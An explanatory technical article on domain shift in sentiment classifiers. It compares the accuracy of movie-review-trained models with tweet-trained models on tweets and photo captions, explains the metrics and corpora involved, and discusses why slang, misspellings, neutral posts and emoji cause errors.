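# Domain shift in sentiment classifiers: from movie reviews and memes to social-media captions and images

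## What is a sentiment classifier, and what is domain shift?

A sentiment classifier is a program that decides whether a text or an image expresses a positive, negative or neutral attitude. Companies run these programs on product reviews, and social scientists run them on tweets, to see how opinions are divided. Many of these classifiers were trained on movie reviews, which are plentiful and often come with a star rating that serves as a ready-made label. The same classifiers make many more errors on social-media posts. Domain shift is the difference between the material a classifier was trained on and the material people use it on.

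### From words to probabilities

The older kind of classifier works on word counts. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, took 1,400 movie reviews, listed the 16,165 words that occurred in them at least four times, and turned each review into a row of 16,165 numbers, one count per word. Their simplest model, Naive Bayes, estimates from the labelled reviews how often each word turns up in positive and in negative ones. For a new review $d$ and a class $c$ it multiplies these frequencies together:

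$$P(c\mid d)\;\propto\;P(c)\prod_i P(f_i\mid c)^{\,n_i(d)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th word on the list, $n_i(d)$ is its count in the review, and $P(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in the training data. Dividing by the total over all classes makes the results add up to one.

Suppose "great" makes up 2% of the words in positive reviews and 0.5% in negative ones, while "boring" makes up 0.2% and 1%. Words not on the classifier's list have no effect, so a review whose only listed words are one "great" and one "boring" scores 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.00004 for positive and 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 for negative. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the probability that this review is negative is 56%.

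Machine learning classified movie reviews more accurately than word lists chosen by people. Two graduate students drew up lists of telltale words for Pang and colleagues, and the lists classified 58% and 64% of reviews correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The study's three learning methods reached 80% to 83% when the researchers recorded only whether each word was present. The remaining difficulty was often phrasing. For example, "How could anyone sit through this movie?" criticizes a film without using an obviously negative word.

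Plain counts also discard word order, so "not good, just long" and "good, just not long" become the same row of numbers. A pretrained encoder keeps the order. This is a neural network (BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best known) that has already picked up the regularities of a language by filling in hidden words in a very large body of unlabelled text. Software first splits a post into words and word fragments and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. The network then revises every vector in the light of the others, layer after layer, so that "sick" beside "beat" ends up with different numbers from "sick" beside "hospital". One vector comes to stand for the whole text, and a final matrix converts it into a score $z_c$ for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

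$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Scores of 2 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative come out as 84%, 11% and 4%.

The final matrix starts out random, and fine-tuning makes it useful. For each labelled example, the training program computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, then adjusts all the weights slightly to make that number smaller. A few passes through the data are usually enough. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on the standard benchmarks of about 82% for word-count models, 94% to 97% for encoders and similar networks, and 97% to 98% for large language models. Part of the increase comes from a change of test, since word-count models reach about 88% on the newer IMDb reviews.

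Neither kind of classifier can abstain. For any input, the probabilities add up to one over the classes in the training data, so a model with two classes will label even a bus timetable positive or negative.

### The text corpora and their labels

The IMDb corpus holds 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative. In *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) labelled the reviews by the reviewers' own scores, counting 4 out of 10 or lower as negative and 7 or higher as positive, and left out everything in between. They also made sure that no film appeared in both the training half and the test half. In an older set of 2,000 reviews, about half of the test items shared a film and a label with a review in the training data, so a model could do well by memorising character names.

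In *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee (2005) first published a corpus of 10,662 short review excerpts from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects critics' verdicts. Half the excerpts come from reviews that the site marks "fresh" (positive) and half from reviews it marks "rotten".

In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) relabelled the same excerpts. They split them into 11,855 sentences, divided those into 215,154 distinct phrases, and had three crowd workers rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. The result is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). Its two-class version, SST-2, drops the neutral sentences and merges the remaining grades, leaving 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing, according to *Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art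 Sentiment Datasets* (2017). *GLUE* (2018), the benchmark collection that made the task famous, uses a different version of SST-2. *GLUE* describes this version as sentence-level, whereas *Towards Efficient NLP* (2021) describes its items as phrases. Both are partly right, because the training file contains many fragments while the test items are whole sentences.

SST reuses the Rotten Tomatoes excerpts but labels them by how the words strike a reader rather than by what the reviewer thought of the film, so an excerpt's label can depend on who assigned it. Socher and colleagues give an example in their supplement: "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine." Rotten Tomatoes labels it fresh because the full review gave the film three stars out of five, but most people who read only the excerpt would call it negative.

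The tweets come from SemEval, a series of shared tasks in which research teams compete on the same data. For the 2017 round, Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov (2019, *SemEval-2017 Task 4*) gathered tweets on trending topics and had at least five crowd workers grade each one on a five-point scale. If three of the five agreed on a grade, the organisers kept it. Otherwise they averaged the grades and rounded the result, using cut-offs that slightly favoured the extremes. The basic task has three classes (positive, neutral and negative), with 50,333 tweets for training and 12,284 for testing.

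*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of about 19 words for tweets and 230 for IMDb reviews. But SST sentences, which come from movie reviews, also average 19 words, so length cannot be the only difference between movie reviews and tweets.

### Three kinds of shift

A domain is a kind of material, such as movie reviews, tweets or photo captions. The source domain is the one a classifier was trained on, and the target domain is the one it has to handle. Lemberger and Panico (2020) point out in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* that ordinary machine learning assumes the two follow the same distribution. Domain adaptation is the set of methods for cases where they do not. Some domains are more alike than others. Yuan and colleagues measured similarity in meaning on a scale where identical collections score 100, and found scores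 of 85 between IMDb and SST, 47 between IMDb and the SemEval tweets, and 40 between SST and the tweets.

If $x$ is a text and $y$ is its correct label, then $p(x)$ is how common each text is, and $p(y\mid x)$ is how probable each label is given the text. A domain is their product, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change between domains.

In **covariate shift**, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ does not. For example, anyone who knows the slang would call the invented post "ngl this view slaps" positive, whether it appeared on social media or in a movie review. But movie reviews hardly ever contain such wording, so a model trained on them has had little chance to learn it.

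**Label shift**, which Lemberger and Panico call prior shift, is a change in the proportions of the classes, $p(y)$, while the texts within each class, $p(x\mid y)$, stay as they were. The best guess for an ambiguous text then moves with the proportions:

$$p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{source}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{target}}(y)}{p_{\text{source}}(y)}$$

Suppose people write "well, that was a day" in 2 of every 1,000 positive posts and 1 of every 1,000 negative ones. If the two classes are equally common, a post containing it has a two-thirds chance of being positive. If 80% of posts are negative, the chance is one third. Although the phrase's meaning hasn't changed, a model trained on balanced data would still label these posts positive and be wrong two times out of three.

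**Concept shift** is a change in $p(y\mid x)$ that occurs because the same text deserves a different label in a different domain. For example, "Cried the whole way through" expresses praise in a review of a drama but grief in a caption to a funeral photograph. This counts as concept shift if $x$ is only the text, but not if $x$ includes the photograph, because the inputs then differ.

A new labelling rule can produce concept shift even when the texts stay the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes experiments that convert five-star product reviews into two classes at a movable cut point and drop the reviews that fall exactly on it. A three-star review is positive when the cut is at two stars and negative when it is at four. The label of the Communion wafer excerpt changes in the same way, because it comes from the critic in one corpus and from a reader in the other.

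Definitions of concept shift vary. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) requires $p(x)$ to stay fixed, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that $p(y\mid x)$ change. Most label shift would also meet the looser definition, so it is safer to reserve the term for cases where the meaning of the label itself has changed. The distinction matters in practice because handling concept shift takes labelled examples from both domains, which is why *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) excludes it. Unlabelled tweets can reveal unfamiliar vocabulary, but not that a familiar sentence now deserves the opposite label.

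Real data rarely contain only one kind of shift. Negative tweets make up 16% of the SemEval-2017 training data and 32% of the test data, which looks like label shift within a single benchmark. The organisers also chose new topics for the test tweets, so the wording within each class will have changed too.

### Accuracy, macro F1 and transfer loss

Accuracy is the share of items a classifier labels correctly. In-domain accuracy is accuracy on held-out items from the source domain, and most benchmark tables report it.

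When the classes are unequal in size, accuracy can flatter a poor model. Macro F1 corrects for this. For each class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

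Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A program that called every SemEval-2017 test tweet neutral would have an accuracy of 48% but a macro F1 of only 0.22. Rosenthal and colleagues rank systems by average recall, which would be 0.33 for this program. They also report F1 averaged over only the positive and negative classes, which would be zero. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same measure.

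The number of classes matters just as much. IMDb and SST-2 have no neutral class, so a model trained on either cannot predict "neutral". Its accuracy on the SemEval-2017 test set could not exceed 52%, even if it classified every positive and negative tweet correctly. Yuan and colleagues ruled out IMDb as a training set for this reason. Other researchers remove the neutral tweets before testing, which makes the task easier than classifying real posts.

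Transfer loss is how much less accurate a model is on the target domain when it is trained on source data instead of target data. For example, a model trained on movie reviews might score 90% on held-out reviews and 70% on tweets, while a similar model trained on tweets scores 78% on the same tweets. Accuracy drops 20 points from reviews to tweets, but the transfer loss is 8 points. The other 12 points reflect how much harder the tweets are to classify, even for a model trained on tweets, so they should not be counted against an adaptation method. The comparison is fair only if both models use the same classes and roughly the same amount of training data.

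### Four routes from a text model to an image

A movie-review model takes words as input, so it cannot process a photograph, which is a grid of colour values. Only text can connect the two, and that text can come from four places. In an invented example, a post has a photograph of a collapsed tent in a muddy field, with "camping, day one" printed across it and the caption "living the dream".

| Route | Text that reaches the movie-review model | Where the text comes from | What classifies a new post |
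|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | "living the dream" | The user who posts the picture | The text model |
| Overlaid text | "camping, day one" | Whoever made the image; character-recognition software extracts it | The text model |
| Image description | "a collapsed tent in a muddy field" | A model or an annotator looking at the picture | The text model |
| Supplying labels | The captions of many other posts | The users who posted them | An image model, from the picture alone |

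By wording alone, the caption is positive, the overlaid text is neutral and the description is mildly negative, though all three belong to one post. A caption often leaves out what the picture already shows. Overlaid text may be half of a joke that depends on the picture, and the software that reads it can mistake its letters. An image description lists what the picture shows and seldom contains an opinion, so it gives a model trained on opinions little evidence of sentiment. Computer-vision researchers often use "caption" to mean a machine-generated description rather than the text a user types.

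The label-supplying approach uses the text model only during training. The text model classifies the captions of a large collection of posts, each picture gets its caption's label, and an image model trains on the labeled pictures. The image model can then classify pictures without any text. The text model's mistakes carry over into the labels. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many pictures, but if campers habitually write sarcastic praise under pictures of collapsed tents and the text model takes it literally, the image model will learn to classify those pictures as positive.

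All four also require a decision about what counts as the right answer. Annotators may judge the picture, the caption or the whole post, and the correct label can depend on which they judge. For example, "positive" can be the right label for the caption "living the dream" even when it is wrong for the whole post.

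## How much accuracy is lost between movie reviews and social-media text?

When the only labels are positive and negative, a model trained on movie reviews usually labels 60% to 75% of tweets correctly, compared with 75% to 90% for a model whose training data include tweets. The ranges are wide because researchers have used different tweets and models, and some comparisons change the model along with the training data. Adding a neutral class lowers accuracy. Almost all measurements are on tweets, and hardly any are on photo captions.

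### A popular movie-review model on tweets

The *SiEBERT* model card on Hugging Face compares two classifiers on 15 collections of text. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was fine-tuned only on the movie sentences of SST-2. SiEBERT is a larger encoder that its developers fine-tuned on all 15 collections, holding back part of each for testing. Both models label text as positive or negative. Three of the collections consist of tweets. Nakov's group assembled one for an early round of SemEval, and the other two come from Shamma and from Speriosu's group.

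| Test data | DistilBERT trained on SST-2 (%) | SiEBERT (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, Nakov | 70.1 | 88.5 | 18.4 |
| Tweets, Shamma | 76.0 | 87.0 | 11.0 |
| Tweets, Speriosu | 71.5 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| Movie reviews, Pang and colleagues | 73.5 | 95.5 | 22.0 |
| Movie reviews, IMDb | 80.6 | 96.0 | 15.4 |
| Movie excerpts, Pang and Lee | 89.7 | 91.0 | 1.3 |
| Restaurant and other reviews, Yelp | 84.8 | 96.5 | 11.7 |
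| Kitchen-device reviews | 80.0 | 98.5 | 18.5 |
| Average of all 15 collections | 78.1 | 93.2 | 15.1 |

The movie-review model does badly on tweets, but the gap between the two models is about as large on reviews. The gap averages 14.5 points over the three tweet sets and 14.2 over the ten review sets. In the rows above, it is largest on full-length movie reviews and smallest on Pang and Lee's excerpts. SST-2 was built from those excerpts, so DistilBERT may have seen some of the test items in training. SST-2 therefore looks like a narrow training set for nearly all other text, and the comparison gives little reason to single out Twitter.

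The scores are also less precise than their decimals suggest. All 15 of SiEBERT's scores are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be if each test set had 200 items. With 200 items, a score of 88.5% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

### Splitting the fall into two parts

DistilBERT scores 91.3% on SST-2's own validation sentences, according to Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, the model's documentation page. On Nakov's tweets it scores 70.1%, a fall of 21.2 points. Some of that fall comes from the tweets being harder to classify for any model. SiEBERT, which had tweets in its training data, gives a rough idea of how much:

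$$\underbrace{91.3-70.1}_{21.2}\;=\;\underbrace{(91.3-88.5)}_{2.8\text{: harder data}}\;+\;\underbrace{(88.5-70.1)}_{18.4\text{: gap to SiEBERT}}$$

The 18.4 points can't be attributed to transfer loss alone, because the two models differ in size as well as in training data. SiEBERT is a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT with about 355 million parameters (adjustable weights), while DistilBERT has 66 million. The larger model would probably do better on tweets even if its only labelled examples were movie sentences.

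Nobody in this comparison trained RoBERTa-large on SST-2 alone and tested it on the same tweets, but results on reviews suggest how much the larger encoder contributes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GLUE-X*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and DistilBERT on SST-2 and tested them on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. RoBERTa-large averaged 93.1%, 6 points above DistilBERT's 87.1%. The difference may be larger on IMDb alone, where Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, report 92.8% for RoBERTa-large after training on SST-2, 12 points above DistilBERT's score in the table. They also found that compressing a model can make it less robust to new data, so DistilBERT is a rather fragile baseline.

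If the larger encoder also adds 6 to 12 points on tweets, the transfer loss on Nakov's tweets is around 6 to 12 points rather than 18. The subtracted points count toward the "harder data" part of the drop, since a DistilBERT trained on tweets would presumably score below 88.5%. This estimate is rough because both corrections come from reviews.

SiEBERT's broad training also complicates the comparison slightly. When its developers trained it on 14 collections and tested it on the one left out, accuracy fell by about 3 points on average, so most of its lead over DistilBERT does not depend on labelled examples from the collection it is tested on.

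### One learning method, different training data

A cleaner measurement keeps the learning method fixed and changes only the training data. Rizgelytė (2026), in *Sentiment Analysis*, a master's thesis at Vilnius University, did this with five collections: IMDb reviews, Rotten Tomatoes excerpts, Amazon product reviews, Spotify app reviews, and a set of 75,000 tweets, from which she kept only the positive and negative ones. She trained each method on one collection and tested it on each of the others. For the in-domain scores, she trained on 80% of a collection and tested on the remaining 20%.

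Most of the methods are older than BERT. Six combine a standard learning algorithm with word counts. Two use word2vec, which represents each word as a vector based on the words that usually appear near it. The last is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a text one word at a time and carries information forward. Their accuracies on tweets were as follows.

| Training data | Word-count models (%) | Word2vec models (%) | LSTM (%) |
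|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 78–80 | 75 | 92 |
| Spotify app reviews | 68–69 | 67 | 70 |
| Amazon product reviews | 64–68 | 70 | 68 |
| IMDb movie reviews | 62–63 | 67 | 62 |
| Rotten Tomatoes excerpts | 59–60 | 45–53 | 57 |

Logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each word, is a representative case. Using word counts that give less weight to common words, a model trained on IMDb reviews scored 86.2% on IMDb and 62.9% on tweets, a drop of 23.3 points. The same method trained on tweets scored 80.3% on tweets, so 5.9 points of the drop reflect tweets being harder to classify, and the other 17.4 are transfer loss. In the other direction, the tweet-trained model scored 69.2% on IMDb, a similar transfer loss of 17.0 points.

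Accuracy also fell between movie-review sites. Logistic regression trained on Rotten Tomatoes scored 75.7% on IMDb, 10.5 points below the IMDb-trained model. The smaller Rotten Tomatoes training set may explain some of this gap, and some of that model's low accuracy on tweets. But size cannot explain why the Spotify reviews were more useful than the IMDb reviews, because the two collections are about equally large. Rizgelytė found that models trained on either movie collection were significantly less accurate on tweets than tweet-trained models, while the difference was not statistically significant for the Amazon and Spotify models. Movie reviews seem to be a poor source domain for tweets, even compared with other reviews.

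The LSTM's transfer loss from IMDb is 30 points, but the 17-point loss is the safer figure for this dataset. The LSTM was no more accurate than the word-count models on IMDb and Spotify, yet it beat them by about 12 points on tweets. Near-copies of the same tweets in the training and test portions would produce such a gap, because a flexible network can memorise them. The LSTM was also unstable. When trained and tested on Amazon reviews, it labelled nearly every review positive and scored 49%.

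Pretrained encoders do better than these methods in general, but they still lose a lot on the way to tweets. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, fine-tuned BERT and the smaller, "base" version of RoBERTa on IMDb, Amazon, TripAdvisor hotel reviews and Sentiment140, a large tweet corpus. Each collection had two equally common classes and 10,000 training items, so neither class balance nor the amount of data favoured one source over another. They then measured how far F1 fell between the source and the target, averaged over the three possible sources for each target:

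| Target | Fall in F1, BERT | Fall in F1, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.119 | 0.100 |
| Amazon | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| TripAdvisor | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 0.240 | 0.271 |

Here, scores fall at least twice as much on tweets as on any kind of review. RoBERTa scores higher in-domain but falls further on tweets, so a stronger encoder does not necessarily narrow the gap between benchmark and practice. These falls are measured from source to target, so they include whatever makes tweets harder for any classifier. They are also averages over movie, product and hotel reviews, so they are not specific to IMDb.

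### What happens with a neutral class

The two-class tests above leave out posts that express no opinion. *More than a Feeling* (Hartmann, Heitmann and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind SiEBERT, pooled results from 272 datasets and 12 million labelled texts. Pretrained models were the most accurate type in this analysis but could be less accurate than popular leaderboards suggest. Of the circumstances examined, the number of classes and text length mattered most for setting realistic expectations.

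The most detailed three-class comparison is an older one, by von Grünigen, Weilenmann and colleagues (2017), in *Potential and Limitations of Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*. They trained a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along a text to detect informative word sequences, on each of eight datasets and tested each resulting model on all eight. The table below shows their results for tweets and reviews, with rows for training data and columns for test data. Each score is the average of F1 for the positive and negative classes. DAI and SEval are sets of tweets, and DIL, HUL and TAC are sets of reviews, though not specifically of films.

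| Trained on | DAI tweets | SEval tweets | DIL reviews | HUL reviews | TAC reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAI tweets | 0.734 | 0.554 | 0.401 | 0.397 | 0.369 |
| SEval tweets | 0.525 | 0.691 | 0.489 | 0.479 | 0.577 |
| DIL reviews | 0.381 | 0.365 | 0.603 | 0.602 | 0.478 |
| HUL reviews | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.567 | 0.666 | 0.535 |
| TAC reviews | 0.395 | 0.480 | 0.501 | 0.517 | 0.714 |

On the SEval tweets, review-trained models score 0.365 to 0.480, which is 0.21 to 0.33 below the model trained on those tweets (0.691). On the DAI tweets, the gap is 0.33 to 0.35. The amount of labelled data cannot explain all of this, since the DAI and DIL training sets are almost the same size (3,274 and 3,420 texts), yet the models trained on them differ by 0.353 on the DAI test.

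A model trained on one set of tweets also does poorly on the other. The DAI model loses 0.137 on SEval, and the SEval model loses 0.209 on DAI. Depending on the pair, this is between two fifths and two thirds of the loss from reviews. Two collections from the same platform can differ in topics, sampling and how annotators defined "neutral", so a model trained on one set of tweets will not necessarily work well on another. Some review collections, however, are nearly interchangeable. The DIL model does about equally well on DIL and HUL.

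Two features of the experiment probably make the losses look larger. von Grünigen and colleagues used scores on the training domain's own test set to decide when to stop training, which inflates the in-domain figures. They also gave each model the preliminary training that best suited its own domain. The three review models first trained on 82 million reviews with labels inferred from ratings, and the two tweet models on 100 million tweets with labels inferred from smileys. The comparison between review and tweet models therefore reflects differences in preliminary training as well as in the hand-labelled texts used in the last step.

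Newer and much larger models have trouble with three-class tweets too. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a Google language model with about 738 million parameters, on 30,000 Amazon reviews from 29 product categories. They wanted a source that was large and varied, on the view that a model with a narrow training set never has a fair chance elsewhere. Its accuracies were:

| Test data | Accuracy (%) |
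|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (in-domain) | 90.9 |
| IMDb movie reviews | 92.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 89.3 |
| SST movie sentences | 75.2 |
| SemEval tweets | 49.9 |

The 41-point fall is the largest in this comparison of reviews and tweets, and the result is little better than the 48% a classifier would get by labeling every tweet in the related SemEval-2017 test set neutral. But the fall doesn't measure the transfer loss, because these tests include no T5 model trained on tweets. The in-domain scores of von Grünigen and colleagues suggest that sorting tweets into three classes is hard for any model.

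The move to Twitter does not explain all of the 41-point drop. The same model loses 16 points on SST sentences, which come from movie reviews but, like the tweets, are short and include a neutral class. On IMDb, which has no neutral reviews, the model scores higher than on its own domain. The 41-point figure and the two-class figures above therefore measure different things, and the larger figure should not be used as a general estimate of what a movie-review model loses on social media.

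### Studies that found little or no loss

Hendrycks and colleagues got more encouraging results when they trained models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, and vice versa. RoBERTa's accuracy was 2.8 and 3.4 points lower on the target dataset than on the source, and two sizes of BERT lost 4.3 to 5.3 points. An LSTM with word2vec vectors lost as much as 26.3 points, falling from 89.9% on IMDb to 63.7% on SST-2.

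The study trained every model on both corpora, so transfer loss can be calculated on the same test set. On IMDb, RoBERTa scored 94.3% when trained on IMDb and 92.8% when trained on SST-2, a loss of 1.5 points. On SST-2, RoBERTa lost 4.6 points and the LSTM lost 23.8. Pretraining thus removed most of the loss between SST-2's short excerpts by critics and IMDb's long reviews by ordinary viewers. Accuracy on the source corpus was a poor guide to transfer loss, since the LSTM was only about 2 points behind the smaller BERT when both were trained and tested on IMDb.

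Results from other review sites are similar. Yang and colleagues showed people instructions and a few SST-2 examples, then asked them to label reviews from the study's four target sites. This put them in roughly the same position as a model trained only on SST-2. Their labels matched the official ones 92.4% of the time, slightly less often than RoBERTa-large's did. A good encoder loses little accuracy when it moves from one kind of review to another.

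The SST–IMDb result is good evidence that encoders cope with a change of length and author within one subject, but weak evidence about tweets. Yuan and colleagues object that SST and IMDb are too alike to test robustness, since both consist of movie reviews. The objection seems right, because by their similarity measure the two datasets are far closer to each other than to the SemEval tweets. The fall in F1 that Harkare and colleagues measured on tweets also supports it.

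Mejova and Srinivasan (2012), in *Crossing Media Streams with Sentiment*, did test on tweets, with encouraging results. They collected blog posts, reviews and tweets about the same 37 films, albums, games, phones and restaurants, so that differences in topic would not be mistaken for differences in medium. For each of the five categories, they trained one classifier to find positive texts and another to find negative ones, using sequences of up to three words. In 43 of 60 tests, a classifier trained on another medium either beat one trained on the target medium or showed no statistically significant difference from it. Reviews were the best training source overall.

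The count is generous, however, because it includes every test in which the outside classifier matched on either accuracy or F1. Review-trained classifiers did so on tweets in nine cases out of ten, but on accuracy alone in only two. This is probably because 77% of the reviews were positive, compared with 36% of the tweets, so a classifier trained on reviews will tend to label too many tweets positive. F1 for the positive class penalizes this error less than accuracy does. A program that labelled every tweet positive would have an accuracy of 36% but an F1 of 0.53.

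When Mejova and Srinivasan pooled all the topics, the review-trained detector of positive tweets had almost the same F1 as the tweet-trained one (0.669 against 0.668), but its accuracy was much lower (44.8% against 69.2%). It might still suit someone who wanted to find as many favourable tweets as possible, but it would badly overestimate the share of tweets that were favourable.

Many of the individual tests were also too small to detect a difference. Among 731 tweets about music, only 10 were negative and 10 were mixed. A blog-trained detector that found none of them (an F1 of zero) was still statistically indistinguishable from a tweet-trained detector with an F1 of 0.333. The study shows that a review-trained model can be useful on tweets about the same products, particularly when labelled tweets are scarce. However, its pooled accuracies show a transfer loss of 24 points for positive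 tweets and 10 for negative ones, so it doesn't establish that the loss is near zero.

### Photo captions

Almost no comparable measurements exist for the captions people write under their pictures. There seems to be no test from 2025 or 2026 that trains a classifier on reviews, applies it to Instagram-style captions and compares it with one trained on captions. People still use ready-made classifiers on captions. *Color, Sentiment, and Structure* (2025), a study of marketing by seven food outlets, ran a pretrained model from Hugging Face on Instagram captions and compared the results between developed and developing countries. In such comparisons, a model that misclassifies one group's captions more often than the other's can produce a false difference in sentiment.

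The nearest recent accuracy figure comes from posts on X (formerly Twitter) that combine text with a picture. *Deep Learning for Climate Action* (2025) reports 67% accuracy for the sentiment of the text in climate-related posts, with too many predicted as positive. Movie-review models have similar accuracy on two-class tweets, but the 67% figure covers a single topic and includes neutral posts. It also doesn't measure transfer from reviews, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model would gain from training on captions.

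Tweets are therefore the best available substitute for captions, but not a very reliable one, because a tweet usually has to make sense without a picture. Anyone who needs a figure for a particular set of captions can get one with fairly little work by labelling a sample by hand, which the SiEBERT model card on Hugging Face recommends for any new use. With 400 captions and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way, small enough to detect losses as large as most of those measured on tweets.

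## Why do movie-review models misread posts and captions?

A movie-review model misreads a post that contains words missing from its training data, uses familiar words in another sense, implies an attitude without stating it, or expresses no attitude. Neutral posts cause the most measurable error, because a model with only positive and negative labels gets every one wrong. Two other common explanations, that posts are too short and that the model depends on film vocabulary, have weaker support. Most of the evidence comes from tweets and reviews, so applying it to photo captions involves some guesswork.

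### Words missing from the training data

Most people would call the invented caption "Lowkey obsessed with this view #nofilter" positive. A word-count classifier ignores any word not on its list. Rizgelytė kept only the 1,000 most common words, so her IMDb-trained models would probably discard "lowkey", "obsessed" and "nofilter", leaving little but "view" to classify.

The word2vec models had a vector for every word in the training reviews. Logistic regression trained on IMDb scored 67% on tweets with these vectors and 62.5% with plain word counts, although the two versions were about equally accurate on IMDb itself. Some of the gain probably came from the vectors covering more words than the counts did. The vectors also place words with similar uses close together, which would help even if both versions covered the same words.

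However, a model needs more than a vector for each word. Von Grünigen and colleagues counted how many words in their datasets were missing from each of three sets of word vectors, which were learned from different kinds of text.

| Vectors learned from | Words missing, two tweet sets | Words missing, three review sets |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 3.0–3.7% | 0.9–1.3% |
| News | 2.4–3.9% | 1.0–1.4% |
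| Wikipedia | 26.5–29.5% | 21.2–21.9% |

Tweets have more missing words than reviews in every row, even when the vectors were trained on 590 million other tweets. But the DIL review model, which started from those tweet vectors, did worse on both tweet sets than the other two review models. On the DAI tweets, where only 3.7% of the words were missing, it scored little more than half as high as the tweet-trained model. Word vectors record which words appear in similar contexts, but the classifier still has to learn which words express approval from labelled text, which here was reviews.

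### Misspellings and hashtags

BERT breaks an unfamiliar word into fragments instead of discarding it. Its tokenizer, the software that prepares text for the network, has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments. It first splits the text at spaces and punctuation. If a word is not in the vocabulary, the tokenizer takes the longest fragment that matches the word's beginning, then repeats this with the remainder until nothing is left. "Communicates" becomes "communicate" and "s", which preserves the meaning. A hashtag such as "#bestdayever" should also break into usable pieces. But "natuee", a mistyped "nature", becomes "nat", "ue" and "e", and "rathee" (for "rather") becomes "rat" and "hee".

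These two examples come from *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020). The researchers were building a system to screen job applicants over WhatsApp and had to deal with many typing errors. They replaced randomly chosen characters in IMDb and SST-2 with characters from neighbouring keys, then fine-tuned and tested BERT on the altered text.

| Characters replaced | F1 on IMDb | F1 on SST-2 |
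|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 2.5% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The 2.5% row is probably the most relevant to ordinary posts. At that rate, about one five-letter word in eight contains an error, and F1 falls by 0.08 on IMDb and 0.03 on SST-2. The bottom row is harder to interpret, because its IMDb F1 of 0.44 is below the roughly 0.50 expected from random guessing, which suggests that training failed.

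The experiment differs from real domain shift in two ways. Kumar and colleagues added the same amount of noise to the training and test data, whereas a movie-review model trains on fairly clean text and then receives noisy posts, which is presumably harder. On the other hand, the experiment's typos were random, and a model cannot learn random typos from examples. It can learn many social-media spellings, such as "gonna" and "soooo", because they recur in much the same form.

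Kumar and colleagues blame the tokenizer for the decline, but their test of that explanation is weak. They tried two other tokenizers on a different task, rating how similar two sentences are, and got worse results. With 5% of characters replaced, the correlation with human ratings was 0.75 for BERT's own tokenizer and about 0.60 for the other two. But BERT had never trained with the other two and treated many of their outputs as unknown words. They scored much lower even on clean text (0.69 and 0.73, against 0.89). Splitting a word badly is therefore better than treating it as unknown, but the test doesn't measure how much the bad splits reduce accuracy. Measuring that would require training a new model from scratch with each tokenizer.

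### Emoji

The original BERT tokenizer replaces most emoji with a single placeholder for unknown symbols, so "just landed 😍" and "just landed 😭" become the same input. RoBERTa's tokenizer works with bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it encodes the two captions differently. But fine-tuning on movie reviews gives RoBERTa hardly any labelled examples of either emoji.

The loss matters because an emoji is often the only sentiment word in a post. *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* (2026) examines tweets collected for sarcasm research. In these tweets, 58% of emoji come at the end, and 92% of those replace a sentiment word rather than accompany one. For emoji at the start of a tweet, the figure is 77%. Sarcastic tweets may use emoji differently from others, so these rates might not apply to posts in general.

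The share of posts with emoji that express sentiment varies by language. In a corpus of South African tweets, *Language-Independent Sentiment Labelling with Distant Supervision* (2025) found such emoji in 60% of the English tweets, 84% of those in Sepedi and 47% of those in Setswana. Emoji are also useful evidence in investors' posts. *FinMoji* (2026) compares classifiers that use the text, the emoji or both to label these posts as optimistic or pessimistic about a price, and concludes that emoji convey strong meaning in very little space.

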